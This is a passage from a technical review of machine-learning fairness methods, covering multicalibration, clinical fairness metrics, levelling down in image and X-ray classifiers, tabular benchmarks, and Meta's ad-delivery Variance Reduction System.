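| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 71.4%, 83.5% |

The original algorithm did not help the first three models, which were already reasonably well calibrated. A newer algorithm reduced the neural network's error from 8.6 to 7.6 points, but this was within the variation between repeated runs. The last three models started with much larger errors and improved substantially.

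The original algorithm gave the same error and accuracy whichever model it started from. Hansen and colleagues let the share of training data reserved for corrections vary up to 100%, and the identical results suggest that the best setting left little or no data to train the original model. If so, the algorithm was replacing the weaker models more than correcting them. The worst-group error also includes sampling noise, since even a perfect model would appear miscalibrated in a small group.

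Results were similar on three of the other four tabular datasets, where well-calibrated models improved by at most one point. On the fourth, a dataset of American mortgage applications, the unconstrained models were less well calibrated, and multicalibration reduced the worst-group error by three to seven points. The lowest error there required reserving 40% of the training data for corrections, which reduced a neural network's accuracy by about two percentage points. On images and text, where data were more plentiful, the original algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six comparisons, although isotonic regression sometimes did as well or better.

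Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) explain in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that standard multicalibration algorithms need so much data because they round the scores into bins at every iteration and correct each bin separately, so each bin must contain enough people. The amount of data required grows roughly with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the calibration error that the developer will accept, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as much data. With the best known methods, it takes about eight times as much, and theory rules out a better rate. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon also analyse an approach that rounds the scores only once, at the end, but they note that this shifts the burden of rounding to the complexity of the models that make the corrections rather than removing it.

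Meta has used a similar approach on a large scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) trains decision trees on the recorded variables and the original model's score. The trees learn where the score is wrong, and the next round starts from the corrected score. Training stops when log-loss on separate validation data no longer improves, so a model that doesn't improve at all keeps its original scores. In live tests, the method outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other production models, it improved log-loss in 88.7% and calibration error in 86.0%.

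These results do not contradict those of Hansen and colleagues. Meta has far more data than a hospital, and trees given all the recorded variables can also correct poor fit unrelated to groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which followed Hansen and colleagues' design but used less reliable labels, found corrections especially useful for models with large initial errors. A hospital with a well-calibrated model and a few thousand patients has little reason to expect a gain. It should first check the true risk at its treatment threshold in each group, then try ordinary recalibration if the error is large enough to change decisions.

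A hospital that uses a multicalibrated model can also impose parity later. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows how to turn suitably calibrated scores into decisions that satisfy various parity constraints by adjusting thresholds, with one parameter for each group even when groups overlap. The risk estimates don't change, so a doctor can still tell a patient their risk, and the hospital can calculate how many useful treatments the constraint prevents. A penalty during training builds the constraint into the scores, which must then be recalibrated before they can be used for either purpose.

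### Which measures to report

Matos and colleagues recommend only three of the 63 fairness metrics they reviewed, each on a condition.

| Metric | What it compares between groups | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup net benefit | Net benefit at a clinical threshold, using each group's own incidence | There is a clear clinical reason to measure usefulness this way |
| AUC parity | How well the model ranks patients | The developer also reports calibration |
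| Conditional statistical parity | Rates of positive decisions among patients alike in relevant factors, such as other illnesses | Those factors are not expected to interact with group membership |

Single-number summaries of calibration call for caution, partly because they treat overestimates and underestimates alike. Developers should show a calibration plot for each group instead. The statin studies support this advice, since a penalised score can overestimate risk at one treatment threshold and underestimate it at another.

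Subgroup net benefit was the only one of the 63 metrics that measured clinical usefulness. In an example from the review, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues predicted type 2 diabetes in 477,558 UK Biobank participants. They set the threshold for referral to a prevention programme at 15% and assumed the programme reduced risk by 58%. Including ethnicity in the model increased net benefit for Asian and Black participants, who each made up about 2% of the cohort.

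Recommending that developers report a difference between groups does not imply that they should train the model to remove it. In the statin experiment, penalising differences in AUC typically lowered the AUC within groups. Matos and colleagues argue that developers should aim for a minimum acceptable performance in every group, guided by clinical relevance, and criticise the field for seldom reporting confidence intervals. This omission is serious when groups are small, as the recalibrated threshold for Black men illustrates.

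### When the assumptions fail

The case against penalties in the statin study assumes that the records measure outcomes equally well in every group. Suppose claims miss a third of the cardiovascular events in one group. A model perfectly calibrated to the claims will give a score of 7.5% to people in that group whose true risk is 11.3%, and net benefit calculated from the same claims will not reveal the error. Pfohl and colleagues recommend studying how the error arises and checking calibration against another outcome that is less likely to be affected by it. Equalising error rates on the faulty records helps only under the conditions set out in the section on biased data.

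The analysis also assumes that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. This is reasonable for an inexpensive drug, but a clinic with 500 places would admit the 500 patients with the highest scores, whatever those scores were. Shrinking all scores towards the average by the same proportion would change no decisions, so the largest source of harm in the statin experiment would disappear. The loss of AUC would still matter, and so would errors that differ between groups, because they can put a patient at lower risk ahead of one at higher risk. Even a perfectly calibrated model would leave more unmet need in some groups than in others if their risks had different distributions. Pfohl and colleagues regard this as an ethical conflict that patients and others affected should help resolve.

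The assumption of equal benefit is the easiest to test with the paper's own figures. The analysis used a 27.5% risk reduction for everyone because LDL cholesterol was almost unrelated to the risk scores in the 32,366 available test results. But LDL varies between people, and by the paper's formula a statin would reduce risk by about 35% for somebody with an LDL of 4 mmol/L and 19% for somebody with an LDL of 2 mmol/L. If the harms are the same, the first person should start treatment at a risk of 5.9% and the second at 10.7%. Two groups with different average LDL levels would then need different thresholds on average, even with a perfectly calibrated model. Patients with diabetes or kidney disease may also need different thresholds, because the benefits and harms of statins may differ for them.

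Patients also differ in how much they mind side effects or taking a pill every day. Someone who considers these harms twice as bad as the guidelines imply should start a statin at a risk of 15% instead of 7.5%. To apply that threshold, the patient and doctor need an accurate estimate of the patient's risk.

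## Experiments on image classifiers and tabular benchmarks

Experiments on images test parity constraints where noise should matter least. A photograph usually shows whether somebody is smiling, whereas a hospital record can't settle whether a patient will return within thirty days, and a large neural network can learn to label almost all its training photographs correctly. In these experiments, parity methods have often lowered accuracy in every group. Researchers have also run many experiments on standard tabular datasets, such as income, credit and re-arrest records, in which a positive prediction often brings a person something they want. There, parity methods have mostly moved favourable decisions from one group to another, which looks at first like evidence against levelling down.

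### When the training data already satisfy parity

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, start from the same split of error into noise, bias and variance that Chen and colleagues used. Most image datasets record one label per picture, so identical pictures never disagree and the measured noise is zero. A large network can fit such data almost perfectly, which brings bias close to zero too. The gap in error between two groups is then approximately

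gap ≈ | variance_A − variance_B |.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 smiling women and 1,000 smiling men, and the network recognises every smile. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds exactly and a penalty for violating it is zero, whatever its weight. On new photographs, the network recognises 90% of smiling women and 80% of smiling men. The penalty cannot reduce this gap because it is calculated only on the training photographs, where it is zero.

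The penalty can still change the network, because it acts before the network has finished fitting the data. Zietlow and colleagues suggest it may work like random noise added to each training step. Random guessing satisfies equalised odds, so a change that makes a network less accurate can also bring it closer to meeting that criterion. This argument does not apply to demographic parity, which a perfect classifier violates whenever the outcome is more common in one group than another.

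The experiments tested seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using 13 labels such as glasses, grey hair and smiling. The groups were men and women, as perceived by annotators. The table compares each method with an ordinary network trained the same way. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, averaged over the labels.

| Method | Accuracy, better-served group | Accuracy, worse-served group | Gap in true positive rates, before and after |
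|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −0.3 | −0.5 | 15.2, 7.7 |
| Classifier trained to tell the groups apart | 0.0 | −0.1 | 15.2, 15.1 |
| Separate outputs for each group | −0.6 | −0.6 | 15.2, 9.6 |
| Adversarial training | −0.5 | −1.4 | 15.2, 18.9 |
| Synthetic balanced images | −0.4 | −0.3 | 12.5, 9.1 |
| Equal opportunity penalty | −0.0 | −2.3 | 12.5, 3.8 |
| FairMixup | −3.4 | −5.1 | 8.0, 3.6 |

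All seven constraints lowered accuracy in the worse-served group, and six lowered it in both groups. In five cases, the worse-served group lost more accuracy. The equal opportunity penalty closed most of the gap in true positive rates by lowering the higher rate by 18 points and the lower one by 9, but the accuracy gap grew from 4.3 to 6.6 points. A developer who looked only at the gap in true positive rates would have chosen a network that was worse for both groups, clearly so for one and barely for the other.

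Two methods raised the lower of the two true positive rates, reweighting by 2.7 points and separate outputs by 9.0. Since accuracy also fell, these gains came with more false positives.

### Adding variety to the training data

If the gap comes from variance, more varied training data should reduce it. Zietlow and colleagues generate extra photographs with a method they call g-SMOTE, which uses a generative adversarial network to convert photographs into lists of numbers and such lists back into realistic photographs. The method picks a photograph, finds others with similar numbers and the same label, mixes the numbers at random, and generates a new face with the same label. In the adaptive version, the extra photographs come from whichever group the classifier currently performs worst on in separate evaluation data.

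Plain g-SMOTE raised accuracy by 0.1 points in the better-served group and 0.2 in the worse-served one. The gains were small but fairly consistent. In another test of the adaptive version, with 10,000 training images and 32 labels, accuracy in the worse-served group rose for 28 labels, fell for two and stayed the same for two. But in the 13-label test, plain g-SMOTE cut the lower of the two groups' true positive rates from 61.3% to 58.3% and widened the gap between them.

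Ordinary data augmentation helped the worse-served group more than adaptive g-SMOTE did, and with less effort. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training pictures, raised that group's accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, while adaptive g-SMOTE alone raised it to 89.6%. The two methods, neither of which relies on a parity condition, together raised it to 90.3%.

The adaptive version mattered more when Zietlow and colleagues defined four groups by sex and label, so that men with a given attribute and men without it were in separate groups. With 160,000 training images, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, which is the kind of trade worst-group training is meant to make. The figures for every method are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best point in training, chosen on the evaluation data.

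### Chest X-rays

A missed finding on a chest X-ray can delay treatment. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 376,206 images from Boston and 222,792 from Stanford. Separate networks predicted a fracture, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any abnormality (labelled "No Finding" in the data). The study grouped patients by sex, by age in four ranges, and by race as White, Black or other.

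The comparison included ordinary training, balanced sampling, a separate network for each group, four methods for achieving equalised odds and three for improving results for the worst-served patients. No method outperformed balanced sampling on any metric for the worst-served group. Balanced sampling sometimes outperformed ordinary training, especially in AUC.

For three of the equalised odds methods, Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the penalty weight and measured the results separately for White, Black and other patients. No group gained at any weight. Wherever the true positive rate rose, the true negative rate fell. Large weights achieved equalised odds, but AUC dropped sharply, and log-loss and calibration error rose. The methods included the penalties on mean scores and on score distributions that Pfohl and colleagues had used on hospital records, and Stephen Pfohl was an author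 of both papers. The X-ray study therefore extends the earlier result to a new kind of data but is not fully independent of it.

The networks had unequal error rates to begin with. At a fixed threshold, the ordinary network wrongly declared a larger share of unhealthy Black patients than of unhealthy White patients free of disease, but it also correctly cleared a larger share of healthy Black patients. AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between the groups. In the Boston data, 44% of Black patients' images and 35% of White patients' images carried the "No Finding" label. The theory predicts such differences in error rates when a score is similarly calibrated for groups with different incidence, so they are not by themselves evidence that the network reads Black patients' X-rays less well.

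The labels were a bigger problem. A program had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist on the team reread 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with the label in only 64% of cases. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The networks also performed worst on older patients, so faulty labels may explain part of that gap. If so, an equalised odds penalty would have worsened predictions for younger patients to match errors in older patients' labels.

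Zhang and colleagues also checked the scores against outcomes that hospitals record more reliably. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a clear X-ray, those in the "Other" ethnic category were more likely to die in hospital. They had found no significant difference in calibration when using the original labels.

### Ten medical datasets

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) broadened the comparison to ten datasets of 110 to 370,955 images each, including skin photographs, eye scans, brain scans and chest X-rays. They trained over 7,000 networks, using ordinary training and ten alternatives. The alternatives included resampling, worst-group training and several methods that try to remove information about age, sex, race or skin type from the network's internal representation.

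No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUC, in the AUC of the worst-served group, or in the gap between groups. This does not prove that the methods are equivalent, because the test compares average ranks across datasets and, with eleven methods, requires a large difference in rank for significance. If all twenty combinations of dataset and patient attribute entered the test, a method would need to rank more than three places above another, on average, for the difference to be significant. Average ranks also don't show how many groups gained or lost, or by how much.

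SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many training steps and does not use patient groups, had the best average rank for both overall and worst-group AUC. It sometimes widened the gap between groups because it helped the better-served patients more. Some methods that ranked above ordinary training on data from the original hospital ranked below it on data from another hospital.

A simpler intervention did help. Zong and colleagues trained ordinary networks with many settings, then chose among them by the AUC of the worst-served group instead of the overall AUC. This significantly improved worst-group AUC, with no significant loss overall. In the Stanford hospital data, a similar rule produced only a few gains and raised the overall calibration error, so a developer who tries it should also check calibration.

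### Image benchmarks in 2026

Researchers often tune a new fairness method more than the ordinary network they compare it with. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned every method separately on each dataset. They used four datasets of people, two of skin conditions and one of birds, grouped by whether the background was water or land. They measured performance by AUC on the skin datasets and by accuracy on the others.

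For each method, the researchers used validation data to select the network that best met a no-harm standard. They preferred a network that benefited both groups, and accepted one that harmed both only if nothing better was available. The table gives the results on test data. Each case is one method applied to one dataset.

| Method | Both groups gained | Only the worse-served group gained | Only the better-served group gained | Both groups lost |
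|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen methods | 29 | 9 | 13 | 39 |
| Two penalties on group disparities | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Worst-group training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Contrastive learning (FSCL) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups did worse in 43% of all cases and in 64% of cases with a parity penalty, even though the selection rule was designed to prevent this. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent images with the same label similarly across groups, did better.

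On HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, the two penalties reduced the difference in AUC between younger and older patients from 4.1 points to 3.1 (on a scale where 100 is perfect ranking). But they also lowered the worse-served group's AUC, from 84.7 to 82.6 with one penalty and to 80.3 with the other.

The same two penalties gave different results on a second skin dataset, Fitzpatrick17k. One raised the AUC by about two points for both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned patients, and the lower of the two AUCs rose from 88.4 to 90.5. RandAugment raised that lower AUC to 90.2 without a parity term. The penalty may therefore have helped by reducing overfitting, as a penalty may also have done for Black patients in the Stanford readmission model.

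The counts include very small changes, and only 49 of the 90 method-and-dataset pairs fell into the same category on validation and test data. DFR, a method that adjusts a network's final layer, improved results for both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in testing. A single favourable experiment, especially one without a separate test set, is therefore weak evidence that a method helps everyone.

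Many methods improved both accuracy and parity on the bird dataset but could not improve both for social groups. Tan and colleagues warn that experiments on artificial associations, such as between a bird and its background, can make fairness methods look more effective than they are.

Foundation models, which developers train on very large, varied datasets before applying them to particular tasks, have not removed these gaps. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, had an AUC of 52 on HAM10000 and 70 on Fitzpatrick17k without further training, while networks trained for those tasks reached 88 and 90. A version of CLIP modified for fairness had a gap of only 2.2 points on HAM10000, but its overall AUC was 53, so it ranked patients of all ages little better than chance.

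Among models that answer questions about pictures, larger ones did not consistently have smaller accuracy gaps than smaller ones from the same family. Across the five non-medical datasets, the gap averaged 10.1 points for Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and 11.1 points with 90 billion. Switching to another family made a larger difference, with a gap of 3.4 points for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model. These models are well behind those available in late 2026. None of the tests applied a parity penalty while adapting a foundation model to a medical task, so they do not show whether a constraint would help there.

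### Who gains on tabular data

Most fairness research uses tabular data, where the results look different. *Software Fairness Dilemma* covers eight methods, including reweighting, adversarial training and the threshold adjustment that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalised odds. It uses five datasets: Adult income records, COMPAS re-arrest records, German credit records, a bank's marketing records and an American medical expenditure survey. Combining these datasets with four types of model and with groups defined by sex, race or age gave 32 tasks, or 256 pairs of method and task.

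The table gives the share of the 256 pairs in which a rate changed significantly. The disadvantaged group is the one the original model selected less often.

| Group | Rate | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | Selection | 64% | 3% |
| Disadvantaged | True positives | 55% | 4% |
| Disadvantaged | False positives | 61% | 3% |
| Advantaged | Selection | 7% | 52% |
| Advantaged | True positives | 7% | 51% |
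| Advantaged | False positives | 7% | 46% |

The pattern was similar for groups defined by two attributes at once, such as race and sex. Across 84 combinations of method and task, the least favoured group's selection rate rose in 68% of them and fell in 5%, while the most favoured group's rose in 18% and fell in 49%.

The paper calls this a zero-sum trade and contrasts it with the levelling down in image classifiers. It suggests that the results differ because of how closely the models fit their training data. Training error on the tabular tasks averaged 9%, which left gaps for a constraint to reduce. Selection rates also changed in similar ways on training data and new data. These results agree with Zietlow and colleagues' explanation.

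However, moving positive decisions from one group to another does not necessarily improve prediction. True and false positive rates mostly rose together in one group and fell together in the other, as they would if a developer lowered the first group's threshold and raised the second's. Counting every extra positive decision as a gain, as Hu and Chen's measure of welfare also does, makes more sense for loans than for surgery.

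Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, separates the two effects better. Its values in the table are calculated from the average rates the paper reports. All changes are in percentage points.

| Method | Disadvantaged: true positives | Disadvantaged: false positives | Disadvantaged: balanced accuracy | Advantaged: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds thresholds | +2.5 | +5.7 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
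| Reweighting | +5.5 | +3.8 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| Adversarial training | +4.3 | +0.6 | +1.9 | −2.5 |
| FairSMOTE (synthetic balanced records) | +8.1 | +5.0 | +1.6 | 0.0 |

Adjusting thresholds to satisfy equalised odds gave the disadvantaged group more favourable decisions but made the model worse at distinguishing qualified from unqualified people in both groups. The same method can therefore appear zero-sum on one measure and appear to level down on another. The other three methods raised balanced accuracy for the disadvantaged group, and FairSMOTE did so without an average loss for the advantaged group. These results are exceptions on this measure, but balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. A group with few positive outcomes can gain from a lower threshold even if the model ranks its members no better.

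The significance test compared twenty random splits of each dataset, so it has the same weakness as the test in the emergency admissions study.

### Losses that also appear without a constraint

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used American census records from 2018 to 2022 to predict income, employment, public health insurance and whether people had moved house. Tomar defined groups by race, by sex, and by the two combined, and compared ordinary training with four alternatives. Three changed the training data, by reweighting it or by blending records to make new ones. The fourth adjusted group thresholds for equalised odds.

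On average, the threshold method narrowed the gap between combined race-and-sex groups by 8.7 points, but it lowered both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group by 13.3 points. The loss in overall accuracy ranged from 9.2 points for predicting employment to 22.8 for predicting house moves.

Part of this loss comes from the choice of measure. The threshold method maximised balanced accuracy, whereas the others aimed for plain accuracy. If 20% of people have an outcome, a rule that flags nobody is right 80% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. A rule with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% scores 70% on both measures. Switching from the first rule to the second lowers plain accuracy by ten points, even though the second is far more useful. Measured in balanced accuracy, the census losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the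 worst-served combination. The averages also include many runs in which Tomar hid some or all of the group labels from the methods, which may have increased the losses.

Tomar then looked at cases in which a method narrowed the gap between races or between sexes by at least one point. Hidden harms occurred in 70% of these cases, meaning that the gap between combinations of race and sex grew by at least one point, or accuracy in the worst-served combination fell by at least half a point.

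Harms also appeared in 55% of cases when two ordinary models were trained in the same way but with different random seeds. The seed changed which records the audit sampled, which changed the results. The figure is so high partly because the smaller groups contain few people. A typical combination had about 160 people in the test data, so one extra mistake lowers its accuracy by 0.6 points, which is enough to count as a harm.

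The next table shows how often the worst-served combination lost at least half a point when the gap by race or sex narrowed.

| Comparison with an ordinary model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds thresholds | 93% | 70% |
| Blending records across demographic groups | 58% | 38% |
| Another ordinary model, different seed | 42% | 39% |
| Reweighting | 27% | 23% |
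| Blending records across states and years | 26% | 32% |

Only the threshold method stayed far above the rate for ordinary reruns on both measures. The lower figures for reweighting do not prove that it protects anyone, because Tomar compared it with an ordinary model that used the same sampled records, while the two ordinary models compared with each other also used different samples.

An auditor would have rejected most of the harmful models anyway, because only 1.7% of the threshold method's successes kept overall accuracy within one point of ordinary training. In those 256 cases, the rate of hidden harm was 62%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 70%, which includes the 55% found when comparing ordinary models with each other. The large losses are therefore evidence about strict equalised odds and do not necessarily extend to the small adjustments a developer might accept.

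Tomar also tested whether the harm fell mainly on one combination. The hardest-hit combination lost 5.6 points more balanced accuracy than the population, but the same gap between two ordinary models was 6.2 points. The evidence fits a general loss better than a loss shifted onto one small group. However, when accuracy in the worst-served combination fell under the threshold method, a different combination had become the worst served in 73% of cases, compared with 58% between ordinary models.

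### Comparing methods at the same level of parity

These results seem hard to reconcile with an earlier and larger experiment. Cruz and Hardt, in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), trained more than 11,000 models for 11 tasks on six datasets. They found that adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model could achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates, and that more elaborate methods did no better.

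Cruz and Hardt wanted to remove two sources of unfair comparison. A new method may look better because its underlying model is more accurate, or because it allows a larger gap in error rates than its rival. Suppose one method reaches 84% accuracy with a gap of eight points and another reaches 82% with a gap of two. The first might also fall to 82% if it had to meet the stricter target, so these figures do not show which is better. "Unprocessing" removes the effect of the constraint by giving each group the threshold that maximises accuracy. Researchers can then compare the underlying models without a constraint, or adjust both to the same gap.

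The result does not conflict with the 13-point loss in the census data. Tomar's method required equal error rates, optimised balanced accuracy and often lacked group labels. Cruz and Hardt looked for the highest accuracy at each point between no constraint and strict parity. The best available compromise can also be worse for every group than the unconstrained model. Their frontier, like the one Wang and colleagues calculated in 2023, measures accuracy over the whole population, so it does not show how many groups gain.

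The result gives developers who have decided to equalise error rates another reason to train an accurate model first and adjust its thresholds afterwards, since a penalty during training does not achieve a better compromise.

### A fixed number of places

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could each take on only a limited number of people or cases. After training the models, they adjusted selection to include a similar share of those in need from each group. This greatly reduced disparities with a negligible loss of accuracy among the people selected.

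A programme with 300 places, like the earlier clinic with 500, only needs to put people in the right order, which is a different task from estimating a patient's risk. Changing the thresholds also changes the decision only for people near the cut-off, whose risks may be very similar.

Suppose a programme selects 300 people and half of them need help, so it finds 150 cases. To equalise true positive rates, it takes 30 places from one group and gives them to another. The people who lose their places have an average risk of 42%, and those who replace them have an average risk of 38%. The programme therefore finds 12.6 fewer cases in the first group and 11.4 more in the second. The total falls by only 1.2, from 150 to 148.8, and the share of places that go to people in need falls from 50% to 49.6%.

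In this example, the constraint helps one group and the average loss of accuracy is negligible, but the other group's loss is much larger. The total loss can also be large. In the earlier example of a clinic that could flag only 250 people, equal opportunity reduced the number of cases found by a third, because the screening test was much more informative in one group. Small losses in several public programmes therefore do not guarantee that losses will be small wherever places are limited.

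It also does not support using fairness penalties in a model for prescribing statins, where treating one patient does not prevent another from being treated and the doctor needs to know each patient's risk, not just how patients rank.

### Choices fixed by the benchmark

Benchmarks fix in advance some choices that people would dispute in a real application. Labels such as wavy hair in CelebA involve no treatment decision from which to set a threshold, and accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad. A one-point gain in accuracy for a group could therefore be a loss once someone specifies how much harm each kind of error does.

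The choice of groups can also affect the result. Tan and colleagues deliberately used attributes for which the networks had shown clear disparities. This makes differences between methods easier to detect, but it leaves out cases where the gap was small from the start and there was little for a constraint to correct.

Experiments on a fixed dataset also exclude the main practical response to a poorly served group, which is to collect better data about it. Hardt and colleagues hoped that equalised odds would encourage developers to do this. When every method receives the same photographs or census records, an experiment can measure the immediate loss from a constraint, but not whether the constraint would have led a hospital to buy a better scanner, recruit more patients or correct its labels.

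## Observation of systems in use

Very few organisations have published results for each group after applying a parity measure to a working system. No hospital, lender or employer appears to have published such results from both before and after the change. Meta's live tests of MCGrad measured calibration, not parity. The two best-documented cases are Meta's system for showing housing advertisements and a model Amsterdam tried out for screening welfare applications. Neither used a penalty in its training objective, so they provide only indirect evidence about penalties.

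### Housing advertisements on Meta's platforms

In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over allegations that it had discriminated in delivering housing advertisements. It then built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which is meant to match the people who see a housing advertisement to the people the advertiser targeted. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to advertisements for jobs and credit.

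VRS counts impressions, meaning the number of times users see an advertisement. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the advertising impressions that the targeted users received in the past thirty days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of this particular advertisement. The settlement's "variance", which is unrelated to the statistical variance discussed earlier, is

variance = ½ · Σ over groups *g* of | eligible ratio_*g* − delivery ratio_*g* |.

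If men and women each make up 50% of an advertisement's eligible audience but men get 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% must meet the same limit by race. Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes.

VRS thus imposes a form of demographic parity, but it does so while an advertisement is running. Advertisements compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen, and an advertisement's value in the auction is

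bid × estimated chance of a click + quality score.

VRS raises or lowers the bid to reduce the variance, but it does not alter the estimated chance of a click. This case can therefore show how parity affects the number of people who see an advertisement, but not whether parity harms a model's calibration.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested VRS by running the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which activates VRS, and once without the label. Meta may reject a housing advertisement that lacks the label, so the study used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and White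 men and women. Six advertisements, three audiences, and separate tests for race and gender gave 36 pairs.

VRS reduced disparity on the agreed measure. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS.

However, an advertisement's reach, the number of different people who saw it, fell by 9.8% on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. With a fixed budget, these are two measures of the same loss. If $20 reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, the cost per thousand rises from $20 to about $22.

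Imana and colleagues examined how VRS affected each group's exposure to advertisements for the hair product, which Meta's system tended to show to Black women. In four of six pairs, VRS lowered the number of viewers in both groups compared (Black and White users, or women and men). This is levelling down in the narrow sense, although seeing fewer hair-product advertisements is at most a minor harm. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men, which did not change their conclusions.

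The voluntary extension had much less effect. With a housing label, Black users received about 43% to 44% of the hair product's impressions. With a job or credit label they received 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% they received without any label. The variance stayed above 10%.

To stop the two versions from competing with each other, the researchers showed them to different audiences, so differences in competition from other advertisers could have affected costs. They also estimated the eligible ratios, which Meta does not publish, from the average delivery ratios of the VRS advertisements. This method assumes that VRS works, which makes its results look closer to the target. But the estimate for Black users, 42%, was close to their 43% share of the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists, so the large fall in variance by race is probably real. Neither Imana and colleagues nor *Addressing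 Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a summary of the findings for the advocacy group Upturn, reports a reply from Meta.

### Gaps in the settlement

An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it receives. The race target allows Meta to exceed the 10% limit for 19% of advertisements. Imana and colleagues calculated that if these were the largest in a set of about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions in total, they would account for 79% of the impressions. The settlement would permit this, but the calculation does not show whether Meta does it.

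An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks compliance using summary data from Meta. It receives no information about costs, so its reviews could not have found the cost increase that Imana and colleagues measured. Ebadolahi recommends judging such systems by reach, ruling out levelling down, and minimising any added cost to advertisers.

### Why a platform might level down

Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, simulate a platform that chooses whether to show each user an advertisement for something valuable, such as a job. The advertiser pays α for a click, the user clicks with probability *p*, and the platform earns β if it uses the space for something else. Its income is highest if it shows the advertisement whenever

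*p* > β/α.

If other advertisers compete more for women's attention, β is higher for women, so fewer women than men see the job advertisement even if both are equally interested in it.

If the groups are the same size, the platform can add a woman to the audience under demographic parity only by also adding a man. When both groups have the same click probabilities, the best threshold for each becomes (β_men + β_women)/2α. The following table applies this rule to the paper's distribution of click probabilities, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women. A click is worth 20 cents, and using a man's space for something else is worth 3 cents.

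| Value of the alternative for women | Men and women who see it, no constraint | Under parity | Under parity, with total impressions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 90, 90 | 90, 90 | 90, 90 |
| 10 cents | 90, 34 | 55, 55 | 62, 62 |
| 25 cents | 90, 0 | 18, 18 | 45, 45 |
| 40 cents | 90, 0 | 0, 0 | 45, 45 |

Parity helps women when competition is moderate, though it reduces the total audience. If competition is strong, the platform does best by showing the advertisement to nobody, which takes it away from men without helping women. In the simulations, this happened once the alternative for women was worth about 35 cents on this scale.

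Baumann and colleagues propose requiring the platform to deliver as many total impressions as it would without the constraint. Under this requirement, 45 women in the last row gain the advertisement and 45 men lose it. The platform bears the cost, since each of those women brings in about 13 cents on average instead of 40. Baumann and colleagues warn that the platform could still pass this cost on to advertisers unless regulators prevent it. A rule based on impressions would also let the platform reach the required total by showing the advertisement repeatedly to the same people.

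The simulation shows an incentive, not Meta's actual reasoning. It assumes the platform knows each user's exact click probability, and it omits the details of the auction. The loss also depends on the fairness criterion. When women were less likely to click but competition for their attention was no stronger, demographic parity reduced the platform's income by up to 4%, while equal opportunity barely reduced it.

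Other designs may lose less than VRS. Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and ran a separate campaign for each. In most comparisons this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. But equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions, so the two methods may not have achieved the same degree of parity. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019), designed an auction that balanced exposure between groups. In their experiments, the platform lost only a small amount of revenue and advertisers still reached similar numbers of users. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?* argues that a platform could earn more by raising the bids or budgets of advertisers who offer economic opportunities, because this would increase competition.

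### Amsterdam's welfare applications

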